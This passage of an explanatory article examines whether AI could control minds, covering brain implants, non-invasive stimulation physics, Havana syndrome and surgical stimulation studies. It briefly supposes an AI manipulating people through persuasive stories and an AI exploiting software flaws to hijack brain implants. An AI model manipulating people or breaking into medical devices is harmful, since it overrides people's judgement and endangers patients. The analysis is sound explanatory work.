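# Whether AI could control human minds: direct brain control, persuasion and dependence

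## What it would mean for AI to control a mind

Mind control by artificial intelligence is the idea that an AI system could determine what a person thinks, wants or does. Some people use the phrase to mean a brain chip connected to an AI, while others mean a chatbot that talks its users into beliefs they would not otherwise hold. The first is mostly a matter of neuroscience and engineering, the second of psychology and politics, and a person can reasonably fear one and dismiss the other.

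The idea of a chip that controls the mind is common in popular writing. In a piece on brain implants that let patients operate machines by thought, the broadcaster TRT World asked whether the devices might one day "take control of the mind". The American radio host Kim Komando (2026), in *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, warned her audience that three technology billionaires "have a plan for the inside of your head". One reader quoted in Science News Explores' *People are concerned about tech tinkering with our minds* imagined walking into a McDonald's and having an implant create an irresistible urge for a cheeseburger. Other readers feared becoming zombies under someone else's command. Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?* reports that focus groups on brain implants often raised the possibility of outside forces taking over people's minds.

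A second version of this fear doesn't involve surgery. The Vigilant Fox's *MIT Says Brain Chips Can Be Injected* reported an epidemiologist's warning that someone could inject microscopic implants into people without their knowledge, and linked this to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The article is an example of the fear but isn't evidence that it is justified. The belief that a distant machine is controlling one's thoughts is also a recognized psychiatric delusion.

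Surveys give a rough idea of how common this unease is. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that 52% of American adults expected hackers to get at people's information "a lot" of the time if brain chips came into wide use, and 51% expected unwanted changes to the brain that often. Fewer people mention control explicitly. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016), 37% of respondents called a chip for sharper thinking morally unacceptable, and 17% of those (about 6% of the whole sample) cited sinister uses such as hacking and control by the powerful. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) asked 806 British adults what would put them off an implant. The risk of surgery put off 595 of them, hacking 289 and a change of personality 246. About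 65% had never heard of the technology before. None of these questions mentioned an AI taking over a mind, so the answers measure wariness of implants more than belief in mind control.

In most of these accounts the controller is human, whether a hacker, a company or a government. Putting an AI in that position does not change whether anyone can build the technology to control a mind.

### Three claims

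The worry contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The first is direct neural control, in which an AI changes a person's thoughts or actions by physically altering brain activity, without going through the senses. The cheeseburger implant is an example, and so would be a signal from a phone mast that planted an idea.

The second is compulsion through the senses, the claim that some image, sound or sequence of words leaves anyone who sees or hears it no choice. Examples include hypnotic triggers in stories and the Cold War idea of brainwashing that motivated the CIA's MKUltra experiments.

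The third is ordinary influence, in which an AI changes minds by the means people already use on each other, including argument, selective information, flattery, lies and companionship. This also works through the senses, but unlike compulsion, the person could have resisted it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors drew part of this distinction in a widely read essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They argued that an AI would not need to wire human brains into a computer, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*, to rule humanity. Mastery of language would be enough, and an AI could get people to shoot each other "just by telling us the right story". They were right to separate control through language from direct control of the brain, but their wording blurs the second claim and the third. Saying that AI could "hack" the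 "operating system" of civilization suggests something nobody can refuse, whereas a listener can doubt a story. Their main precedent is social media feeds, which they blame for polarization and false beliefs about elections. Even if they are right about the feeds, that is ordinary influence on a very large scale, and it doesn't support the idea that words could be irresistible.

### Five tests for control

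Everything a person sees or hears has some effect on them, so "control" has to mean more than "cause". The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrated the difference by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who throws a ball causes its flight but can't change its course after letting go, whereas a drone pilot still has control after launch and can correct for the wind.

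Dennett also used a series of four cases, which his critic Miessler recounts in *Why Dennett is Still Wrong About Free Will*: a doctor gives good advice about heart health, a health fact on a cereal box leads someone to a sensible choice, a picture of a beautiful woman on the box invites the shopper to buy, and a brain implant compels the purchase. All four are causes, but Dennett held that being caused to act is not the same as being controlled. Miessler finds this odd coming from a determinist, who thinks every act has prior causes. That is a fair challenge to a theory of moral responsibility, but there is still a practical difference, because only the shopper without the implant can leave the box on the shelf.

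Four questions help in judging how far an effect amounts to control rather than influence. The first is whether the effect is specific, meaning that the controller can choose a thought or act in advance and produce it. A sedative, for example, changes a mind without producing a chosen thought or act. The second is whether the effect is reliable, working nearly every time on nearly everyone rather than only on a few people in a thousand. The third, which best separates control from influence, is whether the effect can override resistance from a person who knows what is happening and does not want it. The fourth is whether the effect lasts after its cause has stopped.

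The last question is whether the influence is hidden from the person. Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, told Science News Explores that people whose brains are stimulated will believe the result was their own doing. A researcher in Nautilus' *Big Brother of the Brain Is Here* described using a small nudge to the brain in the laboratory to make people move a hand they had not planned to move, after which they explained why they had changed their minds. The same researcher added that such methods can currently affect only very simple things in humans. Hiding the influence may therefore be one of the easier tests to pass, at least for an act as small as moving a hand.

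Three invented cases show how the grading works. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap and the leg kicks. A man passes a poster for a brand of coffee on his way to work. Someone behind a cashier presses a gun into her back and tells her to open the till.

| Test | Knee-jerk reflex | Coffee poster | Voice at gunpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | One fixed movement, never another | Yes, it promotes one purchase | Yes, any act the cashier can perform |
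| Reliable? | Very | No, most passers-by buy nothing | Usually |
| Overrides resistance? | Largely | No | Defeats reluctance, but she can still refuse |
| Lasting? | Under a second | Faintly, perhaps for days | Until the threat ends |
| Hidden? | No | Partly: he sees the poster but may not notice its effect | No |

The reflex is the most forceful of the three, but nobody would call the doctor a mind controller, because the tap can only produce a kick and the signal runs through the spinal cord without any decision by the patient. The gunman comes closest to controlling what someone does, but he doesn't control what she believes, and she will call the police when he leaves. He gets his way by giving her a very strong reason to comply, which requires no neuroscience.

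The cheeseburger implant, if it existed, would do far better than any of them. Its operator could trigger a chosen craving that the customer could not resist and would mistake for hunger. The effect would not need to last, because the operator could repeat the signal at every visit. This is roughly what people fear when they speak of mind control, and it is the standard for judging real devices.

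### Neurons, electrodes and implants

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse runs along it and usually releases chemicals at the far end, which make the next neurons more or less likely to fire. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, though Quanta Magazine's *Can Machines Control Our Brains?* gives 85 billion. Many of the neurons that matter here are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. One area, the motor cortex, helps drive movement, while other areas deal with touch and sight.

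An electrode is a small conductor that can record the voltage in nearby tissue or pass a current into it. Neural stimulation means making neurons fire or stopping them from firing, and it can be done with electric current, magnetic fields, ultrasound or light. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer, stimulates the brain, or does both. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) describes the result as direct communication between the brain and an external computer.

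The best-known implants mainly record brain activity. Noland Arbaugh, the first patient of Elon Musk's company Neuralink, uses his to move a cursor by thought, Vance reports in *The Merge*. In Munich, Michael Mehringer, who was paralyzed from the neck down in a motorcycle accident, has 256 electrodes in his motor cortex, and researchers hope he will one day use them to move a robot arm. Each electrode is small enough to detect a single neuron firing, according to Bruns (2026) in *Kafadaki çip!*. There is one electrode for every 336 million neurons in the whole brain. Bruns also describes an implant from the German company CorTec that both records and stimulates.

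Recording and stimulating the brain have very different aims. The first is used for reading, which means inferring what is in someone's mind from their brain activity, and the second for writing, which means producing chosen mental content.

A computer can read brain signals with little understanding of them. When a person moves a limb, or only thinks about moving it, certain rhythms across the cortex suddenly weaken. Quanta Magazine compares this to the hush in a restaurant after a waiter drops a glass, which is unmistakable even to someone who cannot follow the separate conversations. A computer learns by trial that this change goes with an attempt to move, and that correlation is enough for it to shift a cursor. More detailed reading requires the person's cooperation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University can identify a thought of an apple from brain scans if the volunteer thinks of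 it six times, but the method fails if the volunteer pictures a red apple, then a green one, then a Macintosh computer.

As The Conversation's *Can AI read our minds?* explains, reading a mind in the full sense would require distinguishing the brain states for seeing a red rose, smelling one, imagining one and thinking that red roses are your mother's favorite, and then doing the same for everything else a person can think about.

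Writing a thought into a brain means starting with the thought and producing the activity that carries it, and knowing that the two are correlated is little help. A restaurant owner who hears the room go quiet can guess that a glass has broken, but silencing the room himself would not make the diners believe that one had. To write a thought, an engineer would need the neural code, which is neuroscientists' term for the relation between patterns of firing and the perceptions, memories or beliefs they carry. John Chapin, who helped lead an experiment in the early 2000s that steered rats with brain electrodes, told Discover magazine that he ranked the code with the origins of the universe and of life among the great scientific mysteries.

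### The argument against direct neural control

The case for thinking that an AI could not take over a brain directly rests on four premises.

1. Software can act on neurons only through hardware at or in the head.
2. Stimulation through such hardware yields crude effects.
3. Writing a chosen belief needs a precision, and a neural code, that nobody has.
4. Greater intelligence alone does not supply these.

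If all four hold, direct neural control by an AI is not feasible now or in the foreseeable future. The next four sections test them one at a time.

The first premise is about physics. A program in a data center can influence a person through the senses by putting words on a screen. To make a neuron fire without using the eyes or ears, something has to deliver enough current, magnetic field, pressure or light to the right spot. A phone or antenna that could do this selectively from across a room would refute the premise, and the 6G story depends on such a device being possible.

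The classic objection to the second premise is a bull that stopped in mid-charge in 1963 when the neuroscientist José Delgado switched on an electrode in its brain. The neural engineer Takashi Kozai is unimpressed by talk of mind control. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (2026), he compares normal brain activity to one office sending a request to another, and stimulation to putting a charge on the wires in the walls of the whole building. Every office notices, but none can tell what the message was. Months of work on one electrode may yield an artificial buzz in a finger, or a smudge of light that fades in about a minute. Kozai's examples come from touch and sight, where a patient can at least report what the current did, and he gives no comparable account of beliefs.

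On the third premise, the Princeton neuroscientist Timothy Buschman told Quanta Magazine that he would know which region of the brain to target but not which neuron, and that the same neuron would have a different function in another person's brain. A pattern that worked in one person's brain therefore would not show how to control another's.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because AI systems are improving quickly and may speed up neuroscience itself. Buschman thinks the bottleneck is biology, not technology. He points out that even if each neuron were simply on or off, 300 of them could take 2<sup>300</sup> different states, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 300-letter paragraph has far more possible versions, and people easily write the one they want because they know the language. Nobody yet knows the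 brain's language in this way. Premise four therefore depends on whether an AI could learn it by reasoning alone or would need years of recordings from living brains, as human researchers do.

The premises do not all protect the same people. The first protects anyone with no device on or in the head, which is nearly everyone. The second and third protect patients who already have an implant. If engineers found a way to stimulate brains from a distance, the first premise would no longer be true, but the other three would still hold.

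The conclusion is about whether direct control is feasible, not whether it is logically possible. The brain is a physical organ, and drugs, injuries and electrodes alter moods and thoughts, so a sufficiently precise intervention could presumably alter a belief. The conclusion also applies only to the first of the three claims. An AI that cannot place a belief directly in someone's brain may still be able to persuade them of it.

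## Whether a signal can reach the brain from outside

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane and fires when that voltage passes a threshold. Signals from other neurons normally cause this. A device outside the body has to act through scalp, bone and fluid, and the first premise holds that this takes hardware at the head. Researchers can already stimulate the brain without surgery, using magnetic pulses, electric currents or ultrasound. Whether the premise holds depends on how close the equipment has to be and how much the person has to cooperate.

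### Magnetic coils

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an operator holds a coil of wire against the head and sends a very large, very brief current through it. The resulting magnetic field passes through bone almost unhindered. It rises and collapses so quickly that it drives an electric current in the tissue below, which makes neurons fire. Anthony Barker and colleagues built the first system for human studies in 1985. The 2026 review *Advancements in Clinical Applications of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Using Different Coil Configurations* reports that this system sent a current through a copper coil for roughly 110 millionths of a second, with a peak of about 4,000 amperes; a household circuit breaker trips at around 15 or 20.

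All that current buys a reach of a few centimeters. Along the axis of a circular coil of radius R, the magnetic field at distance z compares with the field at the coil's center as follows:

B(z) / B(0) = (R² / (R² + z²))<sup>3/2</sup>

The magnetic field of a coil with a radius of 4 cm still has 72% of its full strength 2 cm away, roughly where the nearest cortex lies. At one meter it has 0.0064%, so producing the same field there as at 2 cm would take about 11,000 times the current. For Barker's machine, that is about 45 million amperes, compared with about 30,000 in a typical lightning stroke. The energy stored in the field grows with the square of the current, so it would increase by a factor of more than 100 million. This estimate is rough because neurons respond to the electric field that the magnetic pulse induces, not to the magnetic field itself. A more careful calculation changes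 the 11,000 figure by a factor of two or three, which is too little to make stimulating a brain from across a room practical.

A bigger coil could reach farther because its field fades more slowly. By the same physics, a coil two meters across would need only about 50 times Barker's current to match the field at one meter, but it would expose the target's whole body to that field, along with anyone standing nearby. Clinical coils have the same problem. Deng, Lisanby and Peterchev modeled 50 coils in 2013 and found that the ones reaching deeper also stimulated a larger volume of brain. *Comparison of the induced fields using different coil configurations* (2017) found the same for coils designed for deep stimulation, and warned that two of the designs might also excite the optic nerve.

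### Currents through the scalp

A gentler method needs only a battery-powered box that passes a current between two or more electrodes on the scalp. The current, usually one or two milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere), is too weak to make a resting neuron fire. It slightly shifts the neuron's membrane voltage, making the neuron a little more or less likely to fire when other neurons signal to it.

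Researchers have long argued about whether currents this small do even that. In *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits*, Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the current reaches the brain. In rats, they found that a field had to reach about 1 millivolt per millimeter to change how neurons fired. They also placed electrodes inside the heads of human cadavers and applied current from outside. The soft tissue of the scalp diverted 58% of the current and the skull stopped another 16%, leaving about a quarter for the brain. At that rate, it would take about 6 mA on the scalp to produce the field that changed neuron firing in rats. Dead tissue conducts differently from living tissue, but their simulations suggested that a living scalp would divert even more current.

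They also tested the prediction on living volunteers by looking for changes in alpha waves, a rhythm that is strong when people rest with their eyes closed. Currents of 2 mA had no detectable effect. From about 4.5 mA the rhythm changed, but every volunteer also felt tingling or burning on the skin. Many reported dizziness or a flickering light, nearly all had a metallic taste in the mouth, and one asked to stop. Weaker currents may still have subtle effects that build up over long sessions. But a current strong enough to have an immediate effect is hard to miss, so it could not be used secretly.

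Temporal interference uses the same kind of equipment to try to reach deeper into the brain. The 2025 review *Advances in the application of temporal interference stimulation* explains that neurons do not respond directly to electric fields that alternate a thousand times a second or faster. So researchers send two fast currents through the head from different pairs of electrodes, one at 2,000 cycles a second and the other at 2,010. Where the currents overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second, which is slow enough for neurons to respond. In principle, the tissue near the electrodes is not stimulated, because it gets mostly one current or the other.

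Temporal interference stimulation can affect neurons, but it is imprecise. It is more selective than ordinary scalp currents but less selective than TMS or ultrasound, and it needs more current for the same direct effect, according to *Novel NIBS in psychiatry* (2025). *Mapping and modulating brain dynamics in aging and neurodegeneration* reports that in macaques it shifted the timing of neurons' pulses without changing how often they fired. The method is now in early medical trials in people. In *Non‐invasive temporal interference stimulation of the hippocampus in early Alzheimer's disease*, Borella, Alania and colleagues (2025) targeted the hippocampus, a region central to memory, in 21 patients. Each patient wore electrodes for 50 minutes a day over ten days, more than eight hours in all, and the patients tolerated the treatment well.

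### Focused ultrasound

Ultrasound comes closest to precise stimulation without surgery. Neumann and Darmani (2026), in *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, call it the closest non-invasive analogue to an implanted electrode. The waves are rapid changes in pressure, which appear to act on the neuron's membrane and on pressure-sensitive channels in it. Many small sources arranged around the head can send waves that peak together at one point, so the pressure is high there and low elsewhere.

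The most precise system so far for healthy volunteers is a helmet with 256 such sources, which Martin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested on seven people in *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*. Its focus measured 1.3 mm across and 3.4 mm long, a volume of about 3 cubic millimeters. They aimed it at a relay station for vision deep in the brain while the volunteers watched a checkerboard pattern, and activity rose in the part of the visual cortex that the relay feeds. Aiming about 23 mm away, which they tried in three of the volunteers, had no such effect. In a second experiment on four people, 80 seconds of pulses lowered the visual cortex's response for at least 40 minutes. The change was gone in a later scan that began about 140 minutes after the pulses.

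The method requires a lot of the person. Each volunteer needed a CT scan, because every skull bends the waves differently and the computer has to correct for this. Each also needed an MRI scan, which the team used to make a face and neck mask that held the head still. Even with the mask, the target was on average 1.5 mm from its position in the previous session, so the team recalculated the aim each time. Water filled the gap between the scalp and the helmet.

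Ultrasound can't work at long range because it needs water between the device and the skin. Air and flesh differ so much in density and stiffness that about 99.9% of an ultrasound wave traveling through air bounces off the skin. Companies are trying to build smaller ultrasound devices, but these still have to touch the head. No one has yet combined ultrasound reading and writing in one system, in animals or in people, according to the 2026 review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*.

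At the brain's average density, a region of three cubic millimeters contains roughly 200,000 neurons, and the ultrasound pushes on all of them at once.

### Phones, routers and screens

Phones and routers also send out electromagnetic waves that enter the head, but these waves don't stimulate neurons, mainly because they reverse direction too quickly. A neuron's membrane takes roughly 5 to 20 thousandths of a second to respond to an electrical push. A 2.4-gigahertz Wi-Fi signal reverses direction 48 million times in a hundredth of a second, so each reversal undoes the previous push long before the membrane can respond.

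Neurons probably can't follow the slow rhythm of the bursts in a phone signal as they do the slow rhythm in temporal interference, because the membrane responds less and less as the frequency of the waves rises. Temporal interference already needs extra current at 2,000 cycles a second, even with electrodes stuck to the scalp, and a router's waves oscillate about a million times faster.

Radio waves at these frequencies warm tissue. *Computational modeling investigation of pulsed high peak power microwaves* (2021) describes heating as typically the main effect and most other effects as requiring extreme field strengths. Tearing holes in cell membranes, for instance, takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 volts per meter inside the tissue, and would injure a neuron without conveying any information to it.

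A signal sent from a distance would also be hard to aim. A distant antenna cannot focus a wave to a spot much narrower than about half its wavelength. At one gigahertz, in the range phones use, the wavelength inside the brain is around 4 cm, so even the smallest possible spot would cover many brain areas at once. Shorter waves can be focused on a smaller spot but do not penetrate as far. At the frequencies above 100 gigahertz that some engineers propose for 6G, skin absorbs most of the energy within the first millimeter. This weakens the 6G story in particular, because the new part of the network would be the part least able to reach the brain.

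Light from a screen affects the brain through the retina, so it is a sensory influence, and a person can stop it by closing their eyes.

### Microwaves that people can hear

There is one well-documented case of radio waves making people perceive something. In 1947 several people standing near a 75-foot antenna at a laboratory in Mineola, New York, heard sounds that seemed to come from inside their skulls. Allan Frey studied the effect from the early 1960s, and his subjects described "a click, buzz, hiss, knock, or chirp", according to the 2020 review *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy*.

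The sound comes from heating. A strong microwave pulse lasting about 10 microseconds warms the tissue by around a millionth of a degree. The tissue expands suddenly, launching a pressure wave that travels through the skull to the inner ear, which responds as it would to any other pressure wave. *Relativistic-microwave theory of ball lightning* (2016), a physics paper, puts the threshold for hearing a pulse at about 0.1 millijoules per square centimeter. Spread over 10 microseconds, that is 100,000 watts per square meter. A home router radiates about a tenth of a watt in all directions, so a person one meter away receives less than a hundredth of a watt per square meter, more than ten million times too little to reach the threshold.

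In the microwave auditory effect, a machine does send a signal into someone's head from a distance, and the person hears clicks. This probably helps explain why the idea that radio can plant thoughts has persisted. If an engineer managed to shape the clicks into words, the person would hear a voice, and could ignore it or argue with it like any other voice. That would be unpleasant, especially for someone already afraid of being controlled, but it would still work through the sense of hearing.

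To examine whether the effect could be used to hurt people, Foster, Garrett and Ziskin (2021) modeled the sound waves that very intense pulses would produce in tissue in *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be “Weaponized”?* In a commentary on that work, Foster (2023) wrote that pulses at extreme but feasible energies could create physiologically significant levels of sound energy in the head, but that the practical difficulties of secretly beaming them at a person looked daunting.

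### Directed energy and "Havana syndrome"

Some American officials believe that a foreign government has used a signal from outside the body to affect people's brains. In late 2016 diplomats in Havana began reporting vertigo, severe headaches, ear pain and memory loss, and colleagues in other countries later reported similar symptoms. The official findings on the cause have changed more than once.

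In 2022 a panel of experts working for US intelligence agencies concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy "plausibly explains the core characteristics" of some Havana syndrome cases, though there were gaps in the evidence, CBS News reported. The panel found that such energy could travel tens or hundreds of meters and pass through most building materials, according to the Miami Herald. It thought ultrasound was a less likely cause because ultrasound travels poorly through air and walls.

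The agencies were more doubtful, and in 2023 they judged a foreign campaign unlikely. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), five agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor was responsible, and two dissented with low confidence. One saw a roughly even chance that someone had used a novel weapon on a small number of the victims. The other saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. Most laboratory work on radio waves had found no harmful effects, though some recent studies had mixed results.

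In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments, saying they had left out relevant intelligence and suppressed other analyses. She did not replace their skeptical conclusion with another. Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, also describes a device, secretly bought by the government for more than $10 million, that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. In July 2026 the Pentagon renamed its team on the subject "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" and announced nearly $3 million in payments to victims. The new name suggests a cause, but the Pentagon gave no finding on what the cause was. Two producers at the CBS program *60 Minutes* have since published a book arguing that the attacks were real and that parts of the government covered up the evidence. They concede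 that they lack irrefutable proof of Russia's involvement, according to Martí Noticias' *Nuevo libro sigue el rastro de Rusia en La Habana*.

This dispute has limited bearing on the question of mind control. If the book is right and somebody has a portable weapon that can injure people through a wall, the first premise would need careful wording, because a machine at a distance could disturb the brain or the inner ear. But the weapon would do about as poorly on the test of specificity as a blow to the head, because an attacker who causes the reported symptoms of pain, dizziness and memory loss has not chosen what the victim thinks.

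### People who already have an implant

The premise offers much less protection to someone who already has a brain implant. A deep brain stimulator, for example, has a thin wire with a few metal contacts, which a surgeon places deep in the brain, and a battery-powered pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. Doctors mainly use it to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. They adjust it by radio after the operation, so in principle someone else could too.

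An estimated 200,000 people have had one fitted, or about one person in 40,000 worldwide. Far fewer have a brain-computer interface like Noland Arbaugh's.

In 2016, Pycroft and colleagues wrote about the danger of "brainjacking", in which an outsider takes over the settings of a brain implant without the consent of the patient or doctor. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) called such an attack on a deep brain stimulator technically feasible but still hypothetical. It also pointed to documented attacks on insulin pumps, pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces. Implants share weaknesses with other wireless devices. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* (2025) reports that some send data without encryption, so an eavesdropper can read it, and that an attacker may be able to run down the battery or feed false data to the software.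 Implants are harder to secure than phones because the battery is small, replacing it may require surgery, and doctors need to be able to access the device in an emergency.

What an intruder could do depends on how much they know about the patient. A "blind" attack requires no such knowledge. The attacker switches the stimulator off, so that the symptoms return, or turns it up in the hope of damaging tissue. A "targeted" attack uses details of the patient's illness and where the contacts are. *Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces*, a German legal study from 2022, lists pain, altered emotions and loss of impulse control among the possible results. These are serious harms, and the last two are closer to mind control than anything a radio wave can do. The same study describes influencing a person's thoughts as a prospect for the distant future.

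An AI that was good at finding software flaws would make the break-in easier, but once inside it would have only the doctor's controls. It could change the strength, rate and length of the pulses and choose which contacts deliver them, but it could not move the wire to another part of the brain. It would also lack the doctor's main source of information, a cooperative patient who reports what each setting feels like.

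## What brain stimulation makes people and animals do

The second premise is that stimulation has only crude effects, even with an implant in place. In the experiments that come closest to refuting it, patients suddenly wanted to move, a bull stopped mid-charge, a person steered rats from a laptop, and mice attacked a glove when a light came on. Nearly all the human evidence comes from people with epilepsy, brain tumors or Parkinson's disease, because surgeons rarely open a healthy person's skull.

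### Penfield's operations

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield treated epilepsy in Montreal from the 1930s by cutting out the tissue where seizures began. To find that tissue and spare the areas for movement and speech, he kept his patients awake, touched the surface of the brain with an electrode and asked what they noticed. The brain has no pain receptors, so the electrode did not hurt. It made one patient's fingers jump and another see a star coming down.

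*Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts that a small number of patients seemed to relive scenes from their past, with sights and sounds. The scene stopped when Penfield turned off the current and returned when he turned it back on. Penfield (1963) called these "experiential responses" and hoped they would show how the brain records experience. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) discusses a more skeptical explanation, in which the current sets off a new mental event that the patient mistakes for a memory, partly because of the conversation with the surgeon. If that is right, stimulation can lead to a false belief about the past. But Penfield did not choose the scene, and he learned what he had evoked only by asking the patient.

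Late in life Penfield concluded that stimulation had never made a patient believe something or decide something. In *How a Neurosurgeon Showed That Abstract Thought Is Immaterial*, the neurosurgeon Egnor (2025) says Penfield performed 1.1 million stimulations over 1,100 operations and got only four kinds of result: movement, perception, emotion and memory. The total is surely too high, though even a tenth of it would be a large number of stimulations. It assumes two stimulations a minute for eight hours, but surgeons spend much of an operation opening and closing the skull.

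Egnor infers that abstract thought does not come from the brain. A critic he quotes gave a simpler explanation, that a thought needs many areas working together and a single electrode cannot activate them all. Egnor answers that Penfield evoked complex memories in about 5% of cases, which must have involved whole networks, but never evoked abstract thought. Those memories show only that some networks can be activated from a single point. Whichever explanation is right, nobody can use a single electrode to produce a chosen belief.

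### A map of the cortex

The most systematic modern evidence comes from Stanford, where the neurologist Josef Parvizi spent ten years stimulating the brains of epilepsy patients before surgery. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results from 67 patients and 1,537 sites on the cortex. After each burst of current, the patient reported any change in body or experience. If there was none, Parvizi raised the current, up to the safe limit.

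Patients noticed an effect at 37% of the sites. The rate was 55% in the areas for movement and touch, 52% in the visual areas, 32% in a network that helps with planning and control, and 21% in the default network, which is active when people remember, imagine or think about themselves. Weak current does not explain the difference, because the sites with no effect received 6.5 mA on average, while an average of 4.7 mA was enough at the sites that responded. When the team pretended to stimulate 116 times, patients reported an effect 11 times, and five of those reports came from the same person.

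During stimulation, one patient saw a blue and silver star, another felt sexually aroused, and a third watched the doctor's face change, with the nose sagging to the left. Fox and colleagues sorted the reports into eight kinds: bodily sensation and movement, vision, smell, balance, emotion, language, memory and physiological change. They had not ruled out any kind in advance, and they had no category for beliefs or decisions because no patient reported either.

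They explain this by the number of cells each burst directly influences, about 500,000. In the visual cortex, neighboring neurons respond to similar things, so exciting a clump of them produces a flash. Neurons in the areas for abstract thought each take part in many different activities, so exciting half a million at once probably produces no particular experience. In the Scientific American article *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch concluded that no existing tool can reliably evoke any sensation by electrical stimulation, let alone a very specific one.

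This evidence could have missed slight changes in judgment, because the patients were resting with no task to do, and a person lying in a hospital bed might not notice such a change. When patients do have a task, such as reading aloud, the current can make them fail at it. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, a meta-analysis of 4,325 sites, describes surgical stimulation as a tool for brief disruption. Surgeons can stop a patient in the middle of a sentence, but nobody has used an electrode to make a patient say a sentence the surgeon chose.

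### Urges that feel like one's own

Making someone feel an urge to act would be more useful to a controller than making them see a flash of light. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) describes seven patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumors. When the surgeons stimulated the right parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made patients want to move their lips or talk. None of them moved. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) reports that the patients used words like "will" and "desire" without prompting, and that one said he had felt a desire to lick his lips.

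With more current, the patients became convinced that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to writing a belief, and it should count as a small but real exception to the idea that stimulation cannot produce one. The current caused a false belief that the patients sincerely held. However, the belief was about what their own bodies had just done, which the parietal cortex tracks anyway.

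The surgeons then stimulated the premotor cortex, farther forward, and got the reverse. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. One flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but told the surgeons he hadn't felt anything when they asked.

Patients could evidently resist the parietal urge, or at least did not act on it. Stimulating other sites has stronger effects. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, which prepares movements, and patients described urges that seemed to go beyond their own will. Stronger current there produced the movement itself. Delgado, who stopped the charging bull, also had a patient whose hand clenched into a fist even as he tried to keep it open. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," the man said. Stimulation can therefore override a person's resistance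 to a single movement.

People can also fail to notice that stimulation is causing their behavior. Another of Delgado's patients turned his head and body from side to side whenever the current came on, and explained each time that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. He gave these reasons even though he knew he had electrodes in his brain. It is less clear how far this applies to urges. *Free will debates* criticizes Desmurget and colleagues for not testing whether patients could tell an induced intention from a real one. Patients may call a feeling a desire even if it feels different from an ordinary desire.

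Results also vary from person to person. *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex* found that stimulating the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, made five of 23 patients grasp at things, probably because only those five had an electrode in the right place. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* used TMS instead of electrodes and produced sensations of movement from the motor areas but not from the parietal cortex. The researchers aimed at a slightly different spot and used shorter bursts than in the surgical work, so their result does not refute the surgical one, but it is not evidence that anyone could produce the parietal urges without surgery.

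Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated a small part of the cingulate cortex in two men with epilepsy. Both felt their hearts speed up, sensed trouble coming and became determined to get through it, a state Parvizi called "the will to persevere". According to Yong (2013), in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, one man compared the feeling to driving toward a storm on the far side of a hill. He called it mostly positive, a sense that he should "push harder". The feeling came every time the current was on, but never when the team only pretended to stimulate, and not when they stimulated a spot 5 mm away.

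The study had good controls but only two patients. The stimulation also didn't make either man determined to do anything in particular, which is what a controller would want most. The storm and the hill were only one man's way of describing the feeling. Stimulating a nearby area can have the opposite emotional effect. Bijanki, Manns and colleagues reduced anxiety in three epilepsy patients by stimulating the cingulum, a bundle of fibers beneath the cingulate cortex.

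### Mood and impulse under deep brain stimulation

Surgical tests last seconds, but a deep brain stimulator can run for years, so the stimulator's side effects are the best evidence of how constant stimulation affects someone's character and choices.

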